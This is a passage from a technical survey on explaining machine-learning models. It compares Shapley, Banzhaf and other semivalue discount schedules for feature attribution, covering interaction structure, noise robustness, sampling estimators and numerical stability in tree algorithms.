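(x₁ and x₂ and x₃) + (x₂ and x₃) + (x₃ and x₄) + (x₄ or x₅)

The same function can be written as three "and" interactions and one "or" interaction, or as six "and" interactions, since "x₄ or x₅" equals x₄ + x₅ − x₄x₅. In a test on a BERT sentiment model, the sparse extraction was run twice on the same sentence from different starting points. The 100 strongest interactions of each type from the two runs overlapped by only 21 per cent.

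Semivalue scores don't have this problem because they depend only on v, so people can disagree about which interactions a network contains and still get the same scores. Any valid split gives the same result if each "and" interaction receives the discount E[t^(k−1)] and each "or" interaction receives E[(1 − t)^(k−1)]. Under Shapley or Banzhaf the two discounts are equal, so a user can apply the usual discounts to both lists.

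The measurements support the view that well-trained networks concentrate their interactions at low orders, and that Shapley and Banzhaf values will often agree on these networks. Cheng and colleagues plot normalised strengths, so we can't tell from their measurements how closely the values agree. The two are more likely to disagree on the overfitted networks.

### Sparse interactions in language models

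A long text has too many coalitions to evaluate them all. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) assumes that the Fourier expansion is sparse, meaning that nearly all coefficients are close to zero, and that the large ones have low order. It chooses the masks with a method from error-correcting codes. Each large coefficient leaves a recognisable pattern across the masked outputs, and a decoder uses this pattern to identify the features involved. By the paper's formula, 1,000 features require roughly 38,000 model runs instead of 2^1000.

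The SPEX paper tests its method on 160 film reviews with DistilBERT, a small text classifier, and on two question-answering datasets, HotpotQA and DROP, with the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2. The features were words or whole sentences, and an "unknown" token replaced masked features. On long inputs, SPEX reconstructed the models' outputs up to 20 per cent better than methods that score each feature separately.

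Some of the interactions are easy to recognise:

- In "Her acting never fails to impress", SPEX found a joint effect of "never" and "fails", while methods without interactions gave each word a positive score.
- In a HotpotQA example of 128 sentences, its strongest three-way interaction contained exactly the three sentences that human annotators had marked as necessary for the answer.
- GPT-4o mini gave the wrong answer to an altered trolley problem 92.1 per cent of the time. SPEX traced part of the error to a negative four-way interaction among "pulling", "lever" and two occurrences of "trolley".
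- In a picture of a dog with a basketball, it found a positive interaction between the dog and the ball and negative interactions between different parts of the dog, which is a sign of redundancy.

These examples contain both conjunctions and redundancies, sometimes in the same input, so a schedule that favours either end of the range would miss some of them.

The evidence that language models have few high-order interactions is weaker. Kang and colleagues set the decoder to correct five errors because most of the interactions had fewer than five members. In its basic form, the decoder is certain to find an interaction only if its members and the errors caused by noise total at most five. A six-way interaction falls outside that guarantee even without noise, so its absence from the results is weak evidence that the model lacks it. They also report that only about 10^−100 per cent of the coefficients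 in their reconstructions are non-zero, but any list of 1,000 coefficients for an input of 350 features would be about that sparse, whatever the model.

Their accuracy measure weights all masks equally, and with hundreds of features almost every mask keeps about half of them. Good reconstruction is therefore mainly evidence about half-empty inputs, which are the inputs the Banzhaf value relies on. A conjunction of ten sentences that determines the answer for the complete text would be active in only one mask in 1,024 and would hardly affect the measure. The measure also favours Banzhaf over Shapley as a baseline, because under equal weighting the additive model that best reconstructs v has the Banzhaf values as its slopes.

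*ProxySPEX* (2025) uses about a tenth as many model runs as SPEX. It exploits the observation that interactions in language models are often hierarchical, so that a large interaction tends to come with smaller ones among the same features. Whether interactions look hierarchical depends on the expansion used to describe them. A single five-way conjunction has no smaller dividends, but in its Fourier expansion every subset of the five features has a coefficient of the same size. A model that contains plain conjunctions should therefore have a hierarchical Fourier expansion.

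Low order in the Fourier sense also doesn't mean small high-order dividends. Kang and colleagues give the conversion

d(S) = (−2)^|S| · Σ over T containing S of F(T)

A fifth-order coefficient of 0.1 therefore contributes 3.2 in absolute value to a five-way dividend. Shapley and Banzhaf scores can still differ greatly when most of the Fourier expansion's strength is at low orders. The models in these tests are also small by 2026 standards, and larger ones may combine more pieces of text at once.

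### Pair interactions at different context sizes

Some researchers use "order" for something else. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*, always measure the interaction of two features, i and j, and use "order" for the number m of other features in the context. For a context S, the interaction is the change in i's marginal contribution when j is added:

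[v(S ∪ {i, j}) − v(S ∪ {j})] − [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

To measure interaction strength at context size m, one averages the interaction between two features over all contexts of that size, takes the absolute value, and averages again over pairs and inputs. In image, text, tabular and 3D-shape networks, this strength was high when less than a tenth or more than nine tenths of the features were present and much lower in between. The U-shaped curve appeared by the tenth training epoch and remained until the end of training.

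Deng and colleagues explain the dip as a difficulty in learning. There are C(n − 2, m) possible contexts of size m, and by far the most of them are of middle size. If each context pushes the network's parameters in an unrelated direction, the pushes largely cancel when averaged. Their theorem makes the strength of the learning signal proportional to

(n − m − 1) / √C(n − 2, m)

A simpler explanation for much of the dip is that the measurement averages over contexts. Suppose v assigns an unrelated random number to every coalition. The average pair interaction at context size m then has a standard deviation proportional to 1/√C(n − 2, m). With 20 features, this is about 220 times smaller in the middle than at the ends. A low value in the middle can therefore mean that interactions vary between contexts and cancel, rather than that the network has none. Deng and colleagues match their theoretical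 curve to real networks by replacing n with a much smaller effective number of features, which means that the dip in real networks is much shallower than the formula predicts for the actual n.

The curve doesn't directly measure dividend sizes either. If v has no dividends above order two, a pair's interaction is the same at every context size and the curve is flat. If the largest groups with dividends are triples, the interaction changes linearly with m. For example, if a pair has a dividend of 1 and the dividends of the triples containing it sum to −2, its interaction is 1 in the empty context, 0 halfway and −1 in the full context. The absolute value of this interaction is U-shaped, so a U-shaped curve can come from a model without any four-way dividends. The term "high-order interactions" refers to different quantities in this study and in that of Cheng and colleagues, so the two results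 neither confirm nor contradict each other.

The U-shape does affect the choice of discount schedule. Going from context size m to m + 1 changes feature i's average marginal contribution, r_i(m), by the average interaction between i and the other features at size m. If these interactions are weak at middle sizes, a feature contributes much the same whether 40 or 60 per cent of the others are present, and most of the change happens when nearly all of them are absent or nearly all are present. Weighted Banzhaf values with w near 1/2 should then agree with each other. The important choice is how much weight to put on the smallest and largest contexts, where Shapley and the Beta schedules differ most from Banzhaf.

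### Matching the schedule to the interaction

A schedule that favours large contexts, such as Beta(1,4) or leave-one-out, suits a model that contains mainly conjunctions when the user wants to know which features would change the prediction if removed. However, it gives redundant features almost no attribution. Beta(4,1) is suitable when several features are each sufficient for the prediction and the user wants to see all of them.

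Shapley is the better choice when a model may contain both conjunctions and redundancies, or when presence and absence could swap between explanations, because it treats every threshold from "any one" to "all" alike. Banzhaf fits functions that behave like a vote, where a feature matters most when about half of its partners are present. It also gives the best additive summary of the model's behaviour on inputs with about half their features missing, but it is a poor choice for finding the members of a large conjunction or redundancy.

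No discount schedule suits parity. Banzhaf gives every feature zero. When the number of features is even, Shapley does too, and leave-one-out gives each feature −1 because removing any one of them raises the output from 0 to 1. Explaining such a prediction would require reporting the interaction itself.

These recommendations follow from exact scores on idealised functions. A direct test would compare schedules on trained networks that contain known high-order interactions. The experiments in *Seeing Through Distractions* come close, comparing weighted Banzhaf values and several Beta schedules on networks trained on images with a planted marker. Under Beta(4,1), the marker's average score was above its least-core score by 0.479 on ResNet-50 and by 1.331 on ViT-B/16. Under Beta(1,4), it was 0.171 below the least-core score on ResNet-50 and 0.069 above it on ViT-B/16. The paper also proves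 that if a feature's average contribution never rises as contexts grow, moving weight to larger contexts can't raise its score. The experiments still fall short of a direct test because the marker was a misleading shortcut that didn't depend on a fixed set of partners, and because the least core is another attribution method, not a known correct answer.

A suitable experiment would train networks on data whose labels depend on a conjunction, a redundancy and a majority vote among known features, along with features that matter on their own and features that don't matter. With ten to fifteen features, researchers could compute every dividend and check whether the networks had learned the planted interactions under the chosen removal rule. They could then give each schedule the same number of model runs and count how often it ranks the planted features above the irrelevant ones. They could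 also repeat the comparison on networks with different mixtures of interactions, using training losses developed by Deng and colleagues that strengthen or weaken pair interactions at chosen context sizes.

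## Do the noise arguments from data valuation apply to features?

Wang and Jia developed their case for the Banzhaf value with training data in mind, but they also extend it to features. In an appendix, they list earlier papers that use Banzhaf scores to measure feature importance and remark that nobody knew when these scores were preferable to Shapley values. They present their result as the first theoretical account of the Banzhaf value's advantage in robustness. The algebra carries over to features, but the assumptions about noise need checking, because explaining features doesn't involve training a new model for every subset.

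### Where the noise comes from

Some explanations have no noise in v. If a fixed value such as zero replaces each removed feature and the model is deterministic, running the model twice on the same coalition gives the same output. The same is true of the removal rule that Li and colleagues use for decision trees. Where the tree tests a removed feature, the rule follows both branches and weights them by the number of training examples that took each one. When every v(S) is exact, the scores can be exact under any schedule, and a small safety margin does no harm.

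Other settings do produce errors in v(S):

- Background samples: a finite sample of replacement values gives only an estimate of the average that the interventional rule requires.
- Learned models of missing features: a network trained to estimate conditional values makes mistakes.
- Random outputs: a language model that samples its answers, or a network with random dropout left on, can return different outputs for the same input.
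- Retraining: a new random seed gives a different trained model, and with it a different v.

Sampling subsets is a separate source of error. It leaves each v(S) as it was and makes the average over contexts inexact.

These errors differ from seed noise in data valuation in two ways. First, the prediction v(N) is usually exact, because with all features present, a deterministic model's input has nothing to replace. Kwon and Zou, for example, define v(N) directly from the model's output. In data valuation, v(N) is the accuracy of a randomly trained model, so it is as uncertain as the values of other coalitions. Second, errors in feature attribution often affect many coalitions in the same way.

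| Source of error | Is v(N) exact? | Errors in different coalitions |
|---|---|---|
| New background rows for each coalition | Yes | Independent |
| One set of background rows for all coalitions | Yes | Shared |
| Learned model of missing features | Yes, if the original model supplies v(N) | Shared |
| Random outputs | No | Independent, if each run is |
| Retraining the explained model | No | Shared |
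| Data valuation with a new seed for each subset | No | Independent |

Retraining also makes it unclear which model the explanation describes. Averaging over seeds, as Wang and Jia do, makes sense for valuing data, but someone who asks why a bank's model refused a loan wants to know about the model the bank used. If another seed would have produced a model that relies on different features, the two models' scores can differ and both be correct.

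### Independent errors

Suppose that errors in different coalitions are independent, and that v(S) has error variance σ²_s when S contains s features. Each coalition appears exactly once in the score of feature i, either as a context or as a context with i added. There are C(n − 1, s) contexts of size s, so

variance of the score = Σ over s from 0 to n − 1 of C(n − 1, s) · p(s)² · (σ²_s + σ²_(s+1))

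The weights must sum to 1 over all contexts. Minimising the variance under this constraint gives

p(s) proportional to 1/(σ²_s + σ²_(s+1))

If all coalitions are equally noisy, this again gives the Banzhaf value. With ten features, the standard deviation of a score is then 0.0625σ under Banzhaf, 0.215σ under Shapley and 1.41σ under leave-one-out.

Wang and Jia prove a related result that doesn't assume independence. They divide the length of the error in the list of scores by the length of the error in v, and show that the largest possible ratio is smaller for Banzhaf than for any other semivalue. For Banzhaf, this largest ratio is 1/2^(n/2−1), which is again 0.0625 for ten features.

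Making v(N) and v(∅) exact hardly changes the best weights if all the other coalitions remain equally noisy. With ten features, the full and empty contexts would each get a weight of 2/514 and every other context 1/514, whereas with equal noise everywhere each context would get 1/512.

A larger change occurs when the error shrinks steadily as more features are kept. Suppose a model adds up ten independent features, each contributing variance c² to the output. If we estimate each v(S) from its own B background rows, the estimate's error variance is (10 − s)c²/B, because only the removed features vary. The best weights are then proportional to 1/(19 − 2s), which slightly favours large contexts. γ(2) rises from 0.5 to 0.57 and γ(5) from 0.063 to 0.116. The Banzhaf value's error variance is 13 per cent above the minimum, while Shapley's is more than 13 times the minimum.

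If the variance instead halves with each additional feature kept, the best weights are those of weighted Banzhaf with w = 2/3. This agrees with Li and Yu's formula for Kronecker noise when the covariance σ₁₂ is zero. With these weights, each member of a five-way group receives 0.198 of the group's dividend, almost exactly the same share as under the Shapley value. The ordinary Banzhaf value has nearly three times the minimum variance.

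The error can also grow as more features are kept. One way to estimate a conditional value is to average the outputs of the data rows that match the kept features. Each additional feature leaves fewer matching rows, although their outputs may also vary less. The best schedule therefore depends on the removal rule and on how the user estimates v, and finding it requires measuring the errors at several coalition sizes.

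Shapley's extra noise is easier to remove than it appears from these comparisons. With ten equally noisy features, 86 per cent of the variance of a Shapley score comes from two contexts, the empty one and the full one. Across all ten scores, these contexts involve only the 22 coalitions of size 0, 1, 9 and 10. If we repeat these 22 evaluations until their errors are negligible, the standard deviation of a Shapley score falls from 0.215σ to 0.064σ, compared with 0.062σ for Banzhaf. The same remedy is possible in data valuation, but each repetition requires training another model.

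### Errors shared by many coalitions

The error in v, the estimated v(S) minus the true v(S), is itself a value function with its own dividends. Scores are linear in v, so the error in a score is the discounted sum of the error's order totals. An error that acts like a single-feature effect therefore enters the score in full under every schedule.

Independent errors, by contrast, resemble strong high-order interactions. A k-way dividend adds and subtracts 2^k coalition values, so if each value has an independent error of variance σ², the dividend's error has variance 2^k · σ². For a group of five features, that is 32σ². A steep discount therefore suppresses these errors for the same reason that it suppresses real high-order interactions.

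Background rows can produce either kind of error. In the additive model with ten features, if we draw B rows once and use them for every coalition, feature i adds the same amount to each coalition: its own term minus the average of that term over the B rows. The error is then identical under Shapley, Banzhaf and leave-one-out, with variance c²/B. If we draw new rows for each coalition, the variance is 0.02c²/B under Banzhaf, 0.23c²/B under Shapley and c²/B under leave-one-out. Both designs take the same number of model runs, so in this example someone with plenty of data should draw new rows whatever the weights. If the user chose the B rows as the intended reference group, there is no error to reduce.

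A learned model of missing features usually makes errors that are shared across subsets. In their experiments on real data, Kwon and Zou used one network with two hidden layers of 128 units to estimate the output for all subsets. Evaluating such a network on the same subset again gives the same error. If it overstates a feature's effect by 0.3 in every context, that feature's score rises by 0.3 under every semivalue, and sampling more contexts doesn't reduce the error.

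One of Wang and Jia's bounds allows for such errors. They prove that noise in v doesn't increase the number of evaluations their sample-reuse estimator needs, but adds an error that more samples can't remove, which they describe as small. If the typical error in a coalition's value is σ, this added error is at most 2σ per score, however many features there are. It reaches 2σ when the error is +σ for every coalition that contains feature i and −σ for every other coalition. Each of i's marginal contributions is then 2σ too high, so every semivalue gives i a score that is 2σ too high.

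Zhu and colleagues study a shared error in decision trees, where each leaf outputs the proportion of its training examples that belong to the target class. A leaf with 10 such examples out of 30 outputs 0.333. One more example of unknown class would change this to between 10/31 (0.323) and 11/31 (0.355). The user chooses a total number of examples of unknown class, and the method calculates an interval for each Shapley value based on how they might be distributed among the leaves.

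The tree's structure stays fixed, so v(S) is a weighted sum of the leaf values, where each leaf's weight is the probability of reaching it. An error in one leaf therefore affects v(S) for every coalition S that might reach that leaf. Zhu and colleagues note that their results also hold, with different coefficients, for Banzhaf scores.

Suppose the path to the explained input's leaf tests five features once each, and a randomly replaced feature passes its test with probability 1/2, independently of the others. An error of ε in the leaf value then changes each feature's score by 0.158ε under Banzhaf, 0.194ε under Shapley and 0.5ε under leave-one-out. Banzhaf has the smallest absolute error, but the leaf's true contribution to the score is scaled by the same coefficients, so a 5 per cent error in the leaf value causes a 5 per cent error in that contribution under all three schedules.

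### Noise compared with signal

The tree example shows a general problem with comparing variances. Dividing every score by ten would divide the noise by ten without making the explanation any more reliable. Wang and Jia point out that semivalues have different scales and the same absolute change can therefore mean different things, so they prefer to measure ranking stability.

We can instead divide the size of the effect by the noise. The next table shows this ratio, γ(k) divided by the standard deviation of the score, for one k-way dividend of size 1 in a model with ten features. Each coalition's value has an independent error with standard deviation 1.

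| Interaction order k | Banzhaf | Shapley | Weighted Banzhaf, w = 0.7 | Leave-one-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 4.6 | 8.2 | 0.71 |
| 2 | 8.0 | 2.3 | 5.7 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 4.0 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 2.8 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 1.97 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.03 | 0.46 | 0.33 | 0.71 |

Banzhaf performs much better than Shapley for single features and pairs, about the same at order five, and worse from order six. Its noise is the same at every order, but its signal halves from one order to the next. Part of its low variance at high orders comes from shrinking the quantity it measures.

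If v(N) is exact, as it usually is for features, Shapley improves to 1.05 at order five and overtakes Banzhaf there. Leave-one-out rises to 1 at every order, because only one of its two terms is still noisy. If the 22 smallest and largest coalitions are all exact, Shapley is ahead from order three onward, with 5.2 against Banzhaf's 4.0 at order three.

At order five, weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.7 has almost twice the signal-to-noise ratio of either Banzhaf or Shapley, even though the noise is the same in every coalition. The Banzhaf value minimises noise, but it maximises this ratio only for single-feature dividends. For a k-way dividend, the best weights are proportional to C(s, k − 1), where s is the context size. This is zero for contexts too small to contain all k − 1 partners and grows with s. For k = 5, these weights reach a ratio of 1.99, so w = 0.7 is close to the best possible.

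The better schedule depends on the function. If the output is 1 when at least three of five features are present, each feature scores 0.375 under Banzhaf and 0.2 under Shapley, so the ratios are 6.0 and 0.93. Banzhaf has both the larger signal and the smaller noise here. A redundancy of five features has ratios of 1.00 and 0.93, the same as the five-way conjunction, because both schedules treat the two functions symmetrically.

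### Conjunctions and the safety-margin theorem

Measuring ranking stability avoids the problem of scale, but Wang and Jia's theorem covers only τ-distinguishable pairs, in which one feature is better by at least τ on average at every context size. A feature in a pure conjunction can't form such a pair even with an irrelevant feature.

Suppose five of ten features add 1 to the output, but only when all five are present. Let i be one of the five and j an irrelevant feature. In contexts of fewer than four features, neither adds anything, so the average difference between their contributions is zero, which rules out any positive τ. The average is 1/70 in contexts of four features and reaches 1 only when all eight other features are present. Redundant features fail in large contexts instead, because they add nothing there. The theorem covers features whose separate effects outweigh their interactions.

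The formula behind the safety margin still applies to the conjunction if we replace τ with the actual gap between the two scores, γ(k). The smallest error in v that can make i and j tie has length

γ(k) / √(2 · Σ over S of q(S)²)

where q(S) = p(|S|) + p(|S| + 1) and S runs over the contexts without i or j. For the five-way conjunction, this length is 0.83 under Shapley, 0.71 under both Banzhaf and leave-one-out, and 1.50 under weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.7. For a pair it is 5.7 under Banzhaf and 2.1 under Shapley. In general, Banzhaf's length is 2^(n/2−k)/√2, which is below leave-one-out's whenever the group contains more than half of the features.

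These lengths also determine how often noise reverses the order of two features. With independent Gaussian errors of standard deviation 1, a member of a six-way group with a dividend of 1 ranks above an irrelevant feature 75 per cent of the time under Shapley and 64 per cent under Banzhaf. Knowing v(N) and v(∅) exactly doesn't change these percentages, because N contains both features and ∅ contains neither, so both values cancel when we subtract the scores.

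The worst-case argument for the Banzhaf value therefore counts against it for large conjunctions, even under equal noise, the condition that suits it best. The argument still holds for the pairs it covers, which may be most of the important pairs in a model with weak interactions.

### When the contexts are sampled

The comparisons so far assume that we evaluate all 2^n coalitions, which is rarely possible beyond about twenty features. Estimators usually sample contexts instead. *Seeing Through Distractions* describes the standard procedure, which draws a context size according to the semivalue's weights and then a random context of that size.

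Suppose we draw m contexts for feature i in this way, and each evaluation of v has fresh, independent noise of variance σ². Every sampled marginal contribution is a difference between two evaluations, so the variance of their average is

V/m + 2σ²/m

where V is the variance of the true marginal contributions across contexts. The noise term is the same under every schedule. Banzhaf's advantage in the exhaustive calculation came from spreading the weight over 2^(n−1) separately measured contexts, and a sample of m contexts provides only m measurements under any schedule.

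If a coalition keeps the same error each time we evaluate it, repeated draws of one context don't average the error out. The noise term becomes

2σ² · [1/m + (1 − 1/m) · Σ over S of p(|S|)²]

For leave-one-out, the sum is 1, so the noise variance never falls below 2σ². For Shapley with 100 features, the sum is about 0.0002. With 500 draws per feature, Shapley's noise variance is then about 10 per cent larger than Banzhaf's, a much smaller gap than in the exhaustive calculation.

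The remaining quantity, V, can favour either schedule. In the six-feature example, B adds 6 in a random context with probability γ(5) and otherwise adds nothing. Reducing the standard deviation of its estimated score to 10 per cent of the score takes about 1,500 draws under Banzhaf, 400 under Shapley and 144 under weighted Banzhaf with w = 0.8. Leave-one-out needs a single draw because it has only one context. Steep discounts make a conjunction harder to find by sampling because few of the sampled contexts contain all the partners.

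*Seeing Through Distractions* reports the opposite pattern for certain image regions. Their average contribution fell almost linearly as more of the image appeared, both in controlled experiments and in natural photographs. Shapley and Banzhaf give the same score when the fall is linear. But with 100 other features and a total fall of 1, the variation in average contribution across context sizes has a standard deviation of 0.29 under Shapley and 0.05 under Banzhaf. Shapley therefore needs more random draws here, although drawing the same number of contexts at every size would remove this part of the variance.

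Maximum sample reuse can make a larger difference than either of these effects. According to Witter and colleagues, its variance depends on the squared values of v(S), which are generally much larger than the squared marginal contributions that matter when we sample for each feature separately. Wang and Jia's version takes the difference between two means, which cancels any constant part of v but not the variation caused by the other features.

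A simple model shows when reuse pays off. Let each of n features add 1 to the output independently of the others, and let each evaluation have noise variance σ². With M evaluations in total, the approximate variances of a Banzhaf score are

- separate marginal contributions: 4nσ²/M
- sample reuse: (n − 1 + 4σ²)/M

Reuse has lower variance exactly when σ is above 1/2, which is half the size of a single feature's effect. If v is exact, the first method has no error in this model. Reuse is therefore especially useful for noisy training runs, the setting Wang and Jia studied, and can be a disadvantage for a deterministic model.

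Regression can combine the benefits of both methods. Kernel SHAP, a popular estimator of Shapley values, samples coalitions and solves a weighted regression. Kernel Banzhaf extends this approach to Banzhaf values, which is possible because they are also regression slopes. Witter and colleagues report that similar extensions to other schedules have failed to outperform ordinary sampling. One difficulty is that such a regression typically has to estimate the sum of the scores, which adds another error. By the efficiency property, Shapley values sum to v(N) − v(∅), which is often known exactly for features, so the regression can use the known sum instead of estimating it.

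Witter and colleagues' method also did well on Shapley values, where the competing estimators were strongest. Its error was up to 11 times lower than permutation sampling's and up to 6.5 times lower than Kernel SHAP's. Changing the estimator can thus reduce sampling error considerably without changing the discount on interactions.

### Rounding error in decision trees

Computer arithmetic can also introduce errors, even when v is exact and the calculation uses every coalition. Karczmarz and colleagues studied features in this setting in *Improved feature importance computation for tree models based on the Banzhaf value* (2022), and advocated Banzhaf scores for decision trees on the grounds that they are more numerically stable to compute. Wang and Jia report that an earlier version of the paper found the Banzhaf value much more robust than the Shapley value at low numerical precision, and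 say that this validates their theory.

But the theorem concerns errors in v(S), while rounding errors arise in an algorithm's intermediate steps, so two algorithms for the same score can have very different rounding errors. Li and colleagues trace the instability of Linear TreeShap, a fast algorithm for Shapley values, to a matrix it must invert. The matrix's condition number, which limits how much the inversion can magnify small errors, grows exponentially with the depth of the tree and exceeds 100,000 at depth 20. Single precision has relative rounding errors of up to about 6 × 10⁻⁸, so magnification by 100,000 could produce an error of 0.6 per cent. In double precision, the same factor would be harmless. This could explain why low precision hurts some Shapley calculations so badly.

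Karczmarz and colleagues also present a Shapley algorithm that avoids this matrix, but Li and colleagues found that one of its steps amounts to solving a similarly unstable equation. They first tried a different matrix with a condition number of exactly 1. This reduced the errors, but in deep trees some intermediate numbers became too small for the computer to represent, and the errors grew again.

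Their more accurate algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap, uses Gauss–Legendre quadrature, as Quadrature-TreeSHAP does. The quadrature weights are positive and sum to 1, so they can't magnify the rounding errors in the weighted Banzhaf values they combine. TreeGrad-Shap and Linear TreeShap compute the same Shapley value, so Linear TreeShap's far larger errors came from its algorithm, not from the Shapley value itself. With a stable algorithm, rounding error gives little reason to prefer Banzhaf to Shapley.
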